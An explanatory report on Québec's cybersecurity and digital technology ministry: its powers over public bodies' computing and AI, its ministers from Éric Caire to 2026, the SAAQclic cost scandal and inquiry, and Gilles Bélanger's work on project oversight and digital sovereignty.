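# The leaders of Québec's Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, from Éric Caire onward

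## What was the ministry, and who has led it?

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN) was the ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology of Québec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province. It opened on 1 January 2022 to bring the provincial government's computing, cyber defences and online services under one minister. It also set rules for how public bodies could use artificial intelligence. Three ministers led it under the Coalition avenir Québec (CAQ), which governed from 2018 to October 2026. The Parti Québécois (PQ) then took office, and that autumn the ministry's staff moved to the Treasury Board (Conseil du trésor), the cabinet committee and secretariat that control Québec's spending, staffing and contracts.

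### Why the government created it

Before 2022, two organisations shared the work. The government chief information officer (*dirigeant principal de l'information*), an official in the Treasury Board's secretariat, was responsible for computing policy and oversaw projects. Infrastructures technologiques Québec, an agency created in 2020, ran common infrastructure and administrative systems for other public bodies and brokered their cloud services. Éric Caire was in charge of digital transformation from 2018 as a minister delegate, a minister who handles one subject under another minister's authority.

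In an October 2021 cabinet memo, *Projet de loi édictant la Loi sur le ministère de la Cybersécurité*, Caire and Sonia LeBel, then president of the Treasury Board, argued for a merger so that one body would both write the policy and run the operations (LeBel and Caire, 2021). They wrote that public bodies' nearly 500 computing projects in the government's infrastructure plan did not necessarily match the government's priorities or one another. They added that public bodies varied a good deal in how well they protected themselves, and that no minister had the job of coordinating help for citizens and businesses against cyberattacks. The government planned to spend more than $4.3 billion on computing in 2021–2022 and had 3,992 systems to look after. Both ministers had an interest in the merger, and Caire took charge of the new ministry two months later, but the division of work they described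 did exist, and the law that followed had to undo it piece by piece.

The National Assembly, Québec's legislature, passed the bill unanimously on 2 December 2021, according to a government press release on CNW, *Éric Caire est nommé ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2021). *An Act to enact the Act respecting the Ministère de la Cybersécurité* (2022), published in the Gazette officielle du Québec, abolished the infrastructure agency and transferred nearly all its employees to the ministry. The agency's communications staff went to the premier's department, and its lawyers and notaries went to the justice ministry. Treasury Board employees who worked on the same functions also moved to the ministry, and the new minister took over the computing powers of the Treasury Board's president.

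The ministry had 2,038 employees, according to its annual report for 2024–2025. It had to steer a much larger workforce. LeBel and Caire counted 22,868 people working in computing across the public administration in December 2020, including 4,330 external staff. Other organisations therefore did most of the government's computing, and the ministry's influence depended heavily on what it could require of them.

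### What the minister and the deputy minister could require

Those powers come mostly from an older statute, the *Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion des ressources informationnelles*, which covers "information resources", the legal term for the government's computing. The version in force in June 2022 (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2022) applies to "public bodies", which include ministries, school bodies, colleges, health institutions and many agencies.

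The minister could set standards for these bodies and issue directives, which became binding once the cabinet approved them. The minister could also audit a body's compliance or impose supervision on a project, for example through a watch committee.

The statute gave the MCN's minister a good view of other bodies' projects but rather little power to stop them. After an audit, the minister made recommendations to the minister responsible for the body concerned. The two ministers could jointly demand corrections, or recommend that whichever authority had the power to authorise the project suspend or stop it. Only the minister responsible for the body could withhold its funds, on the Treasury Board's recommendation.

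Caire obtained firmer wording in December 2023 with Bill 38, published in the Gazette officielle du Québec as *An Act to amend the Act respecting the governance and management* (2024). It expressly requires public bodies to apply the rules made under the law and makes each body's chief executive answerable for doing so. Each year, the minister proposes a list of priority projects to the government, and the bodies responsible must put those projects first. The minister can also order a body to use the ministry's cybersecurity services or, in a cybersecurity emergency, to remove a piece of software. The bill did not change the joint procedure for halting a project.

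The deputy minister, the senior civil servant who runs a ministry under the elected minister, handled much of the routine supervision. The founding act also made the MCN's deputy minister the government chief information officer. In that role, the deputy minister advised on strategy and budgets, could require any public body to account for a project, and could issue binding written instructions to public bodies. The deputy minister also published a periodic status report on projects that met the minister's criteria. Information officers in the ministries and other bodies reported to the chief information officer on their projects, and the chief could recommend replacing any who did not do the job. The deputy minister was also the government's head of information security, head of digital transformation and manager of digital data, though the law allowed each of these duties to be delegated.

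### How far the powers reached AI

The general terms of the June 2022 law and Bill 38 cover artificial intelligence, though neither names it. The law defines a "project" as any set of actions that leads to the development, purchase, upgrading or replacement of an information asset or service. A ministry that buys a chatbot or builds a program to sort applications therefore has a project, and must follow the usual authorisations, standards and instructions. University research is exempt. Bill 38 also added a power to run pilot projects in digital technology, including AI, for up to three years, with a possible fourth.

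Reporting was the easiest thing to demand of public bodies, since the minister and the chief information officer could already require any information about their computing activities. In February 2024, Caire's ministry used its authority to introduce the AI declaration requirement, under which public bodies must report their AI systems and projects to the MCN (CNW, *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible*, 2024). The idea came from a recommendation by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a government advisory council, for a public register of such systems.

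As chief information officer, the deputy minister could in effect let an AI project proceed while others waited. A notice from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique explains a suspension of public bodies' virtual assistants based on generative AI, which composes text in reply to a request. The suspension was to last until the ministry had shared the findings of its own experiment, so that each body would not pay separately for similar work. One of the exceptions was for assistants whose business case the chief information officer had recommended.

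These powers concerned the government's own use of AI and applied to private companies only in limited cases, such as when they took part in a pilot project.

### State corporations and the SAAQ

The law treats public bodies and "government enterprises" differently, and a state corporation can be either. The enterprises include the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which invests public pension money, and LeBel and Caire also counted the electricity company Hydro-Québec among them. Enterprises had lighter duties than public bodies. Each had to adopt and publish its own computing policy, taking account of the law's aims, and give the chief information officer certain information about its systems and projects. It could withhold that information if it showed that disclosure would probably reveal an investment strategy or seriously damage its competitiveness. Bill 38 let the government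 extend the information security rules to an enterprise if the enterprise's own minister joined in recommending it. The extension did not cover AI rules unrelated to security.

The Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec (SAAQ), which insures drivers for injury and issues licences and registrations, was subject to the stricter rules. The law lists it among the public bodies "in the exercise of its fiduciary functions", broadly its work as trustee of the drivers' insurance fund. Unless the government exempted it, the SAAQ owed the ministry the same reports and compliance as other public bodies. In February 2023 it launched an online service, SAAQclic, which led to the affair that ended Caire's time as minister. The better legal excuse for the affair is that Caire could not have halted the project alone and that Bill 38's firmer duties arrived ten months after the launch, not that the SAAQ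 lay outside the ministry's authority.

### The ministers

Premier François Legault announced Caire's appointment on 15 December 2021, two weeks before the ministry opened. The National Assembly of Québec's page *Éric Caire* records his reappointment on 20 October 2022, after that year's election, and the end of his term on 27 February 2025. Gilles Bélanger's dates come from the Assembly's page *Gilles Bélanger*. The source for France-Élaine Duranceau is *New Quebec Premier Christine Fréchette's Cabinet picks are in* (2026), a list by the consultancy Enterprise Canada of the cabinet that Fréchette formed in April 2026. The date matches the end of Bélanger's term. The titles of Alain Therrien and Anne Nguyen come from the Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres*.

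| Minister | Post | In office | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Éric Caire | Minister of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology | 1 January 2022 to 27 February 2025 | CAQ |
| Gilles Bélanger | Minister of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology | 28 February 2025 to 21 April 2026 | CAQ |
| France-Élaine Duranceau | President of the Treasury Board, also in charge of cybersecurity and digital technology | 21 April 2026 to October 2026 | CAQ |
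| Alain Therrien | Minister responsible for Government Administration and president of the Treasury Board | From October 2026 | PQ |
| Anne Nguyen | Minister delegate for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology | From October 2026 | PQ |

Duranceau's appointment put the ministry under the president of the Treasury Board, and its staff followed months later. Nguyen is the first person in the table with AI in her title. Neither her title nor Therrien's includes the word "cybersecurity". After resigning, Caire returned as parliamentary assistant to the minister of cybersecurity and digital technology from September 2025 to April 2026. For nearly all of that time, the minister was the person who had succeeded him.

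### The deputy ministers

Pierre E. Rodrigue became the first deputy minister on 1 January 2022. His appointment order, in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2022), lists his previous post as chief information officer at the Treasury Board, so he brought that role to the ministry. One of his assistants, Olivier Blondeau, came from the infrastructure agency, where he was vice-president.

Stéphane Le Bouyonnec followed on 23 October 2023. The order appointing him, in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2023), lists no predecessor, so someone may have filled in between the two. His contract ran to 16 December 2027 at $253,942 a year, less a deduction for his public pension, but he left in 2026. He was a former CAQ member of the National Assembly, where he sat from 2012 to 2014, and not a career civil servant. CNW's *Nominations du Conseil des ministres* (2020) described him as a consultant in private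 practice when the cabinet put him in charge of high-speed internet and special connectivity projects.

Bélanger knew that work well. He became the premier's parliamentary assistant for high-speed internet on 16 December 2020, the same day as the cabinet meeting that appointed Le Bouyonnec. In March 2025, a month after Bélanger became minister, the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 443-2025* (2025) transferred responsibility for high-speed internet to the MCN, which brought both men back to the project.

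There is very little record of what either deputy minister said publicly about AI. In March 2025, the ministry held an online event on bringing the government into the age of AI. *Le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique célèbre la cinquième édition* (2025), from the Cabinet du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, reports an audience of more than 2,000. However, the event's theme is weak evidence of what the ministry's senior officials thought about AI.

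In November 2024, Le Bouyonnec received a seven-page briefing note on AI and automation experiments, *État de situation des expérimentations en matière d'intelligence artificielle et en automatisation* (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2024). Minutes of the ministry's executive committee, which the ministry released with passages blacked out, list no agenda item on AI at the four meetings between November 2024 and February 2025 (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025). At the last of these meetings, the committee set aside 45 minutes for digital sovereignty, which is how far a government controls where its data and systems are, who supplies them and whose law applies.

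The assistant deputy ministers for cybersecurity are also hard to quote, because their public record consists largely of appointment notices. Lise Girard, a lawyer from the public security ministry, took the post on 27 March 2023 (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, *Nomination de Mme Lise Girard à titre de sous-ministre adjointe*, 2023). Yvan Fournier, who had run computing for a regional health authority, succeeded her on 14 November 2024 (Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, *Nomination de M. Yvan Fournier à titre de sous-ministre adjoint*, 2024).

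None of the assistant deputy ministers on the executive committee had AI in their title. Jonathan Kelly was probably the closest to a head of AI, since the November 2024 briefing note came from his digital transformation branch. The most specific remarks from inside the ministry come from a lower rank. Slides from ENAP, Québec's school of public administration, summarize meetings with Alexandre Poulin, a director general at the MCN, and Thierry Warin, a researcher. The points listed include the importance of data, the difficulty of recruiting AI specialists and the very low success rate of digital projects, but the slides do not separate Poulin's views from Warin's.

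## What did Éric Caire do about digital government and AI, and what led to the resignation?

Éric Caire trained as a computer programmer and spent years in opposition attacking how Québec bought computer systems. In February 2015 he demanded a public inquiry into the government's computing contracts, saying that billions of dollars were disappearing into systems that did not work. The remark resurfaced ten years later, when *« C'est vrai qu'il devenait une distraction »* (Sioui, 2025) reported that Caire had resigned as minister over the cost of a computer system.

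### One government, one digital plan

Caire's main idea as minister was that the government should modernise as a single organisation. He explained it at length on 28 November 2023, while a committee of the National Assembly examined Bill 38 clause by clause. In the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Journal des débats de la Commission permanente de l’économie et du travail* (2023), he complains that public bodies were keen on digital projects, of which there were 2,538, but thought mostly about their own organisation. When Michelle Setlakwe, an opposition member, suggested that they worked in silos, he agreed at once and added that cybersecurity had the same problem.

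The clause under debate gave the minister "leadership" of digital transformation and cybersecurity across the public administration. Setlakwe asked whether it added any powers. Caire answered that it only made explicit what was already implicit. He wanted public bodies to change their habits, so that one needing property management software, for example, would first ask the ministry whether another body already had some or whether several could share the cost. He also wanted to keep the list of priority projects short, which meant some bodies would have to wait.

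Caire also complained about whom the projects served. One body, which he did not name, had submitted a plan mostly for improving its internal processes. He thought it excellent for employees' comfort, but it put services to the public second. He intended to correct such plans by using the minister's power to set "expectations".

Caire applied the same reasoning to AI. He told the committee that most public bodies would never have enough work for their own AI team, so the ministry should pool specialists and lend them out. He was proud to have just recruited one from Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal. He added that in 2022 the ministry had gained 175 more people from private companies than it had lost to them.

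Much of this programme depended on public bodies being candid with the ministry. Setlakwe asked Caire whether some of them resisted opening their books and exposing their difficulties. Caire, speaking about public bodies in general, said no, and that they worried more about the extra work. The SAAQ had already launched SAAQclic, and a public inquiry later found that its managers had by then spent about four years hiding the cost from ministers.

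### AI, from the consultation to the declaration requirement

The government's 2021–2026 strategy for AI in the public administration predates the ministry. Caire cited it in April 2023, when the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec to run a public consultation on how to govern AI. In his statement in the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie's *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), Caire stressed the strategy's point that AI in government needs public acceptance. He said the technology was still emerging and people had to question it, understand it and learn to use it responsibly. With proper rules, he said, it could become an essential tool for the government's digital transformation. Caire was therefore interested in AI mainly as a way to improve the administration, while the consultation covered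 society as a whole.

The council brought together nearly 250 experts, collected more than 420 written contributions and held a forum for about 1,500 people. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy (2024) presented the results in *Prêt pour l’IA* as 12 priority recommendations and 25 others. They argued that years of laissez-faire had already caused harm through disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and that Québec should start work on a framework law without delay. The law would apply to companies as well as public bodies and would be based on the severity of the risks. It might, for instance, give everyone the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system while receiving a service. An authority independent of the executive would enforce the law and draft its regulations.

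On 29 February 2024, less than four weeks after the council unveiled the report, Caire responded to its proposal for a public register with the AI declaration requirement. According to CNW, the requirement covered any initiative that aimed to use AI, as well as formal projects and existing systems. Public bodies also had to carry out any recommendation or government framework the ministry might issue on AI.

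He presented a centre of expertise in AI, analytics and automation at the same time. Its teams were to help public bodies with their projects and set standards and objectives for each new project. The announcement's examples of objectives were better and more efficient services, lower costs and a better experience for the public. The council had worried about discrimination, but the examples did not include protection from it.

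A public college might, for example, plan to use AI to sort admission applications so that staff read the most promising ones first. Under the requirement, the college must declare the project to the MCN at the planning stage and answer any questions from the chief information officer. If the ministry then recommends that an employee review every rejection, the college must comply. But the February announcement does not require the college to tell applicants about the system, or give them a place to look it up.

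The council's register, as the announcement described it, would have listed systems already in service. Caire's declaration requirement also covered projects and early initiatives, so the ministry could spot two bodies paying for the same thing, or raise a concern before anyone signed a contract, which fits his wider programme. However, declarations to a ministry don't let applicants, journalists and researchers check what the government is doing, as a register would. The council also wanted an independent supervisor, whereas the ministry receiving the declarations was promoting AI to the bodies that made them.

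The announcement described these measures as Caire's first intentions, and a law covering private companies went well beyond his ministry's responsibilities. Luc Sirois, who directed the council, publicly welcomed the announcement as an important step.

### The launch of SAAQclic

SAAQclic was the public portal of CASA, a programme to replace the SAAQ's ageing computer systems. In 2017 the SAAQ signed a ten-year, $458 million contract with a consortium of LGS, which IBM owns, and the software company SAP. The fullest account of what followed comes from the Gallant commission, a public inquiry under judge Denis Gallant that the government set up in March 2025. Its *Sommaire* (2026) describes the programme as too big, too ambitious and too rushed.

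The SAAQ insisted on replacing the old systems all at once. Testing went badly in the autumn of 2022, and some people proposed delaying the launch by eight weeks to four months. The SAAQ's board allowed six weeks, and the programme's teams cut back the tests to meet the new date. The SAAQ closed most of its services on 27 January 2023 and opened the portal to the public on 20 February.

The site was slow or unavailable. People who could not get through went to the SAAQ's counters, as did customers sent by car dealers who could not complete transactions online. Long queues formed, and the SAAQ had to call the police to some of them. Police officers also lost access to the SAAQ's systems, which led to unjustified arrests and detentions. The transport minister, Geneviève Guilbault, took over the response to the crisis and suspended some fees and the ticketing of drivers without a valid licence.

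Caire's ministry supplied the Service d'authentification gouvernementale, the login used at the launch. The SAAQ was the first large public body to use it. During the crisis, Caire assured Premier François Legault that the login was not the cause of the queues. The Gallant commission later found that the technology worked well, but that the process for proving one's identity was complicated. Many people failed to create an account and went to a counter instead. The commission called the login a significant factor in the crisis and said the MCN had done too little to publicize it beforehand.

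### The bill, and the argument over who knew

Guylaine Leclerc, Québec's auditor general, published her report on 20 February 2025, two years to the day after the launch. She put the cost at about $1.1 billion, about $500 million more than planned, and concluded that SAAQ managers had hidden crucial information about costs and delays. The SAAQ accepted in a press release that day, *Rapport de la Vérificatrice générale du Québec* (2025), that it should have postponed the launch.

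Several other figures circulated during the affair, and they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $458 million | The consortium's contract, as signed in 2017 |
| $638 million | The auditor general's figure for the whole 2017 budget, including about $264 million to operate the system |
| $682 million | Development only, after the SAAQ settled a dispute with the consortium in September 2020 |
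| $620 million | Development as it turned out, after the SAAQ cancelled the later phases |
| $955 million | The SAAQ's 2025 estimate for development and operation until 2027, for a smaller system than it first planned |
| More than $1.1 billion | The auditor general's estimate, which tries to compare like with like against the original plan |

Caire said in his defence that the SAAQ had deceived him, and the table helps to explain how. Lecavalier and Larin (2025), in *« On va aller au fond des choses », dit Legault*, write that the auditor general criticised the programme's managers for leaving operating costs out of their reports from September 2020. A budget that had reached about $945 million then appeared as $682 million, a little above the original $638 million. Caire said that these were the figures he saw in 2022.

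He also blamed his opponents, arguing that the PQ had exempted the SAAQ from certain controls in 2014 and that the Liberals had then awarded the contract (Porter, 2025, *La pression du fiasco monte sur le gouvernement Legault*). The PQ had granted that exemption, but the National Assembly revoked it in 2017. The inquiry later revealed that Caire had supported giving the SAAQ a new exemption in 2020.

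Karl Malenfant, the retired SAAQ vice-president who had run the programme, replied in an interview with Le Devoir, *« Moi, j’ai été le cobaye »* (2025). He said he had never hidden information, and that he had met Caire several times and told him that not everything was going well. He argued that the project's price should not include operating costs, just as a car's purchase price does not include its upkeep.

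Malenfant also said the MCN had used his teams as guinea pigs. The SAAQ was supposed to be the seventh body to adopt the ministry's login, after others had found the bugs, but during 2022 the ministry told his teams they would go first. On the weekend before the launch, he said, the login could handle only three customers at a time, and accents in first names later crashed the systems. Caire denied that the login played any part in the failure and thought it deserved praise. The inquiry's finding on the login was somewhere between the two men's positions, but its finding on the money went heavily against Malenfant.

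### The resignation

Le Devoir then reported that the SAAQ had told Caire about the rising costs in June 2022, eight months before the launch. According to Sioui, Malenfant and the SAAQ's chief executive gave Caire and his deputy minister, Pierre E. Rodrigue, a document that budgeted $416 million for the central phase of the programme, up from an initial $97 million.

This is a serious problem for Caire's defence, because leaving out the operating costs could have misled him about the total but could not have hidden a fourfold increase in the largest part of the programme. On 27 February 2025, he told the National Assembly that he had never admitted knowing of cost overruns in 2020 or 2022. He then acknowledged to reporters that he had seen the $416 million figure in 2022.

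The Journal de Québec made a graver accusation the same day, reporting that Caire had signed a ministerial order nine days after learning of the overruns, and that the order let the SAAQ get around Treasury Board rules and hide another $222 million from the public. Caire called this false and cited his ministry's lawyers. The evidence on this point is better for him. Lecavalier and Larin noted that the auditor general had mentioned no such order, and the Gallant commission later found that the SAAQ never told the government in 2022 that it was considering adding $222 million to the contract.

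Caire insisted that morning that he would stay, and Legault had supported him until then, according to Global News' *Quebec minister Éric Caire resigns over SAAQclic scandal* (2025). Later that day, Caire resigned as minister but kept his seat. He wrote that he reproached himself only for not having been suspicious enough, and that he had become a distraction, which Legault agreed was true. Hours earlier, Rodrigue had withdrawn from a new appointment as head of the Office des professions, which oversees Québec's regulated professions.

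Legault said on the day of the resignation that he did not intend to call a public inquiry, but he changed his mind within days. He explained that the government answers to the public even for the failures of a state corporation, according to *Enquête publique déclenchée sur le fiasco SAAQclic* (Mercier-Ross and Beaulieu-Lépine, 2025).

### Caire's testimony

Caire testified before the inquiry on 26 and 27 August 2025. The most damaging evidence was an email he had sent his chief of staff in September 2021. He wrote that the SAAQ's project had been late and over budget "for a long time" and that he doubted a staff shortage could fully explain this. According to Global News' *Ex-minister tells Quebec auto board scandal inquiry he knew project was over* (2025), he told the commission that he knew about the overruns but not how large they were. That is difficult to reconcile with what he told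 the National Assembly in February.

In *Caire, LeBel relive SAAQClic fiasco for Gallant commission* (Pratka, 2025), Caire comes across as inattentive more than dishonest. In August 2020 a senior official told him that the project would be at least a year late, and he gave it little thought. He said that a note sent to his office that month about changes to the cost and scope never reached him. In September 2021 he missed a meeting about the project with François Bonnardel, then the transport minister, to attend a road safety event in his constituency. He did not arrange another because the people who had gone seemed reassured. The figures he received in June 2022 did not astonish him. He said he relied on his team for budgets.

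Caire was harsher about the launch, saying that as a programmer he had never seen people report hundreds of bugs after a release. He blamed the SAAQ's leaders for going ahead, but also said, "We didn't do our jobs."

Other witnesses said that ministers have limited control over state corporations, which have their own boards. This defence helps Caire but is only partly convincing. The SAAQ answered to the transport minister, not to Caire, and Sonia LeBel, then president of the Treasury Board, testified that her only leverage over its spending was a hiring freeze. But since 2017 the law had required the SAAQ to get the Treasury Board's approval for computing projects above $10 million, and the chief information officer was supposed to make sure that it followed the rules.

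### What the inquiry concluded

Gallant published his report on 16 February 2026, after hearing 129 witnesses. He placed most of the blame on the SAAQ. His commission concluded that the SAAQ's management had knowingly lied to ministers and members of the National Assembly, mainly between 2019 and 2023, to hide the growing cost. CTV News reported that the SAAQ apologised that evening and accepted that its senior management had failed to keep elected officials properly informed.

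The Gallant commission therefore upheld a large part of Caire's claim of deception, but it did not clear him. It found that he learned of the delay in August 2020, became worried, and then involved himself very little. In the autumn of 2021, Bonnardel's office tried to alert Caire and his staff to the programme's total budget and the SAAQ's lack of openness, but they continued to play "un rôle effacé" (a background role). In June 2022 the SAAQ finally gave Caire the true value of the contract and the $682 million budget, but it still did not explain to the government's politicians how much that budget had grown since 2017.

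The commission was at least as critical of Rodrigue. Caire had protested in February 2025 that SAAQclic did not appear on the government's project dashboards. The commission found that it was missing because the SAAQ had split the programme into many small projects, so that no public report showed the total, and had stopped seeking the Treasury Board's approval for the large ones. Rodrigue, already chief information officer, fully understood from the summer of 2020 that this did not meet the law's requirements.

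In October 2020 he recommended a new exemption that would let the SAAQ approve its own large projects if it reported on each of them. Caire, then minister delegate, accepted. Bonnardel never authorised the request, and the SAAQ continued to operate outside the rules without the central administration intervening. The commission concluded that the chief information officer had helped keep the information inaccessible by not making the SAAQ comply. Malenfant misled him as well. In March 2023, Rodrigue drafted a note for the premier that put the programme's budget at $458 million, while Caire sent the premier's office a document with the correct amount.

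Although Caire could not stop the project alone, for much of this period he could have asked why it was missing from the dashboards when he knew it was late and over budget, and he could have insisted on the reports that the law already required.

The commission's first recommendation was a central body with expertise in digital projects and the authority to use it. Public bodies would need its written opinion before undertaking a digital transformation. In the Gallant commission's *Déclaration* (2026), his statement on the report, Gallant said that the MCN could fill this role if it gained enough power to shape decisions. The commission found that the ministry and its centre for digital excellence had too little influence on projects and relied on the goodwill of other public bodies. During the Bill 38 debate, Caire had pointed to the centre as a place where public bodies could turn for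 help, but more than two years after the bill passed, they were still not required to do so.

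## What did Gilles Bélanger set out to do?

Before entering politics, Gilles Bélanger helped organisations install large business software. In the 1990s he worked for Andersen Consulting, now Accenture. He spent years on supply-chain programs and integrated management systems, the type of product the SAAQ had bought. In the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Journal des débats de la Commission permanente des finances publiques* (2025), he recalls projects that went very well and "horror" cases that ran over budget.

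Bélanger was still working on internet access when François Legault made him minister on 28 February 2025, the day after Caire resigned. In the Cabinet du premier ministre du Québec's *Ajustement au Conseil des ministres* (2025), Legault praises his commitment and his expertise in connectivity and digital innovation, but doesn't mention SAAQclic or AI. Bélanger said the premier told him to keep computing projects on budget and on time.

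A month later, Bélanger's previous responsibility, high-speed internet, moved to the ministry too. The order of 26 March in the Gazette officielle du Québec transferred its staff, programmes and budget from 1 April. Bélanger already knew something about depending on a foreign supplier from that work. About 1% of Quebecers got their connection from Starlink, the American satellite service, and he acknowledged some risk that it could cut them off.

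### The dashboard

The government publishes a dashboard of its computing projects, with green, yellow and red lights showing each project's status. At the budget hearing on 8 May 2025, Michelle Setlakwe, who had questioned Caire about Bill 38, called the dashboard terse, incomplete and uninformative. Bélanger hardly defended it, saying that some projects were watermelons, green from every side but red and full of seeds when he cut them open. He was checking all 209 projects then under way, worth about $2.5 billion, one by one.

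Setlakwe had found a radio communications project that had stalled for 633 days while all its status lights stayed green. Dave Roussy, an assistant deputy minister, replied that his team had needed to rethink its approach and that the project had since restarted, but he did not explain why the lights had stayed green.

She also asked about the health network's finance, purchasing and staffing system, which had an authorised cost of $202 million and an estimated cost of $430 million. Bélanger said several times that he had not authorised or paid for any overrun, which did not address whether the system would cost twice its budget.

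Legault had told the National Assembly that morning that overruns totalled about $100 million. Bélanger could not confirm the figure. He later suggested that it was net of about $118 million in savings on other projects. That would put the gross overruns at roughly $218 million, less than the $228 million gap on the health system alone.

Setlakwe then asked whether public bodies were splitting projects to keep the lights green. Bélanger said he was looking into that, and into whether they were moving costs to maintenance or operating budgets. Mylène Martel, another assistant deputy minister, said that a body could not split a project once its business case was approved. This is true, but it does not cover a body that divides the work before seeking approval.

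Bélanger complained mainly that he lacked power. He could order an audit, send letters and ask for information, and the ministry had made more than 2,000 such interventions and follow-ups in 2024–2025. When Setlakwe asked whether he could end a project that was going badly wrong, he said no. He could not do so alone, but he could have acted jointly with the minister responsible for the body concerned. Setlakwe pointed out that the National Assembly had strengthened the ministry's powers in late 2023.

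He also wanted a say in drafting contracts, so that suppliers would share the risk. He said overruns were certain if a contract was an "open bar".

Haroun Bouazzi, another opposition member, thought the ministry should rely less on outside staff. It had 1,070 consultants, at about $125 an hour, and 2,038 employees, at an average of about $105,000 a year. Bélanger replied that it made no sense to hire permanent staff for temporary projects, and suggested a balance of one-third external staff to two-thirds internal. The ministry was already close to that.

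### AI and pupils' data

Bouazzi's questions about AI concerned the education ministry's use of it to predict which pupils would drop out. He said at least 11 school organisations were collecting data for this purpose, including pupils' birthplace, home language, marks, absences, learning difficulties and behaviour problems, and their parents' education.

Bélanger had heard of the project only in general terms. He did not know where the education ministry kept the data or whether it needed parents' consent. Bouazzi told him that the ministry did not ask for consent and that parents could not opt out, whereas a private company needed consent to use an email address. Bélanger said he did not find this normal, but he could not confirm it and did not commit to changing it. Martel said that officials had assessed the privacy risks and followed the government's principles on AI.

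Bélanger said he needed Bill 82, then before the National Assembly, to be able to question other ministries about such projects. This was one of his least convincing answers, because the law already let the minister demand information about any public body's computing, and the AI declaration requirement had been in force for more than a year. Martel's reply suggests that the ministry had even used that requirement to check whether the project respected people's rights, so the problem seems to have been mainly that Bélanger had not been briefed.

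### The digital identity law and the priority list

Bill 82 came up throughout the hearing as Bélanger's remedy for the ministry's weakness, but it mainly dealt with a national digital identity, a way for people to prove who they are when using government services online. Caire had tabled the bill in November 2024, and Bélanger took over its examination in committee.

Bouazzi wanted the bill to prohibit storing digital identity data on systems subject to foreign laws, such as those of Amazon or Microsoft. The government's side had refused his amendments by the hearing. Bélanger replied that consultations would determine which data the government collected and that it would store sensitive data securely.

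The bill became law on 28 October 2025. *Énoncé de politique de souveraineté numérique et d’approvisionnement en technologie de l’information* (Bélanger, 2025), a paper for the cabinet, describes two of its effects on the ministry. The minister may develop ways to strengthen digital sovereignty in the government's computing, and must propose an overall vision for the telecommunications the state needs. Neither would let a minister stop a failing project. Bélanger had predicted in May that the bill's new tools would "probably not" be enough. The Gallant commission, which reported almost four months after the law passed, still wanted a central body with more authority.

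Bélanger also inherited the annual list of priority projects that Bill 38 had created. His *Proposition du Portefeuille des projets prioritaires en ressources informationnelles 2025-2026* lists 37 projects, 30 of them from the previous year's list. They include the digital health record, new systems for the courts and the provincial police, and the digital identity service. The ministry had considered nearly 95 projects, and public bodies had 1,413 active ones. The projects on the list still needed the usual authorisations.

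A project could qualify if it was already under way or matched a government priority, such as health or education. The list therefore tended to confirm choices public bodies had already made. None of the 37 project descriptions mentions AI.

### Microsoft and digital sovereignty

The budget hearing fell in the same week as a major SAAQclic outage, so much of the discussion was about Microsoft. Bélanger blamed the company for a fix that had spread problems across a dozen servers. Bouazzi suspected that the SAAQ's own staff had installed an update without testing it properly. Bélanger answered that Microsoft had guided the change, declined to say who was at fault, and said he would require the SAAQ to prepare a contingency plan.

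Bélanger thought the government's contracts with two American suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon, came to more than $1 billion. Santé Québec, the agency that runs the public health network, had just agreed to pay Microsoft $270 million over three years for 400,000 office software licences.

Bélanger was worried about American law as well as outages. The US CLOUD Act can oblige American companies to hand over data held abroad, so he considered a server in Québec run by an American company as exposed as one in the United States. He said the US government could obtain Quebecers' data, but he could not say that it wanted to.

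Bélanger planned to find out where public bodies kept their data and move the sensitive part to the government's own cloud, a set of data centres that the ministry runs. He wanted to wait before replacing office software, because it would be expensive and he was not sure that an alternative would work as well. "I prefer to be an early follower," he said in English. Setlakwe objected that the government was moving further towards Microsoft, including for its telephones.

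Even the government's cloud used Microsoft technology. Sylvain Goulet, the assistant deputy minister for infrastructure, said that his teams controlled it completely and installed the updates themselves, but he later acknowledged that some functions might still have links to Microsoft's public cloud. Goulet now expected the move to shared data centres and clouds to save $100 million a year from 2034–2035, five years later than planned. Bouazzi recalled that in 2019 Caire had promised those savings within three years.

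Bélanger took the subject to the cabinet on 9 December 2025. He wrote that Québec lacked a specific, politically endorsed position on digital sovereignty and on how to buy technology. He thought that doing nothing would expose the government to incompatible systems and wider failures. He considered a policy that would bind the whole government immediately, but rejected it as likely to be hasty and badly suited to a fast-changing field. He recommended first publishing a statement of direction, which needed no money, and then consulting on a policy.

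It had eight aims. Five concerned control: more use of the government's cloud, data centres under Québec's jurisdiction, open-source and custom-made software, a shared platform for building applications, and lessons from other countries. The other three were economic. Bélanger wanted to use contracts more strategically, build local expertise and preserve major technology investments in Québec, including foreign ones.

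The cabinet paper presents AI mainly as an opportunity. Bélanger expected demand for AI to increase demand for data centres, which Québec could power with its hydroelectricity. He also thought AI could make custom software more practical by helping programmers document code and find and fix flaws.

The government published a more cautious version in February 2026, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de politique de souveraineté numérique et d’approvisionnement en technologie de l’information* (2026). Many of its verbs are in the conditional. Public bodies would have to bring their projects and purchases into line only if the government later adopted a policy, set priorities and began the work. The ministry also added a promise that such a policy would not harm major technology businesses already operating in Québec. It is hard to see how the government could greatly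 reduce its spending on Microsoft, for example, and be sure of keeping that promise.

Bélanger obtained a published statement, but no binding policy appears to have followed before he left in April. *Digital Sovereignty*, a commentary from the Montréal technology organisation eQualitie, later questioned whether Québec had missed its chance, citing his departure and the decision to put the ministry under the Treasury Board.

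### Binding rules on generative AI

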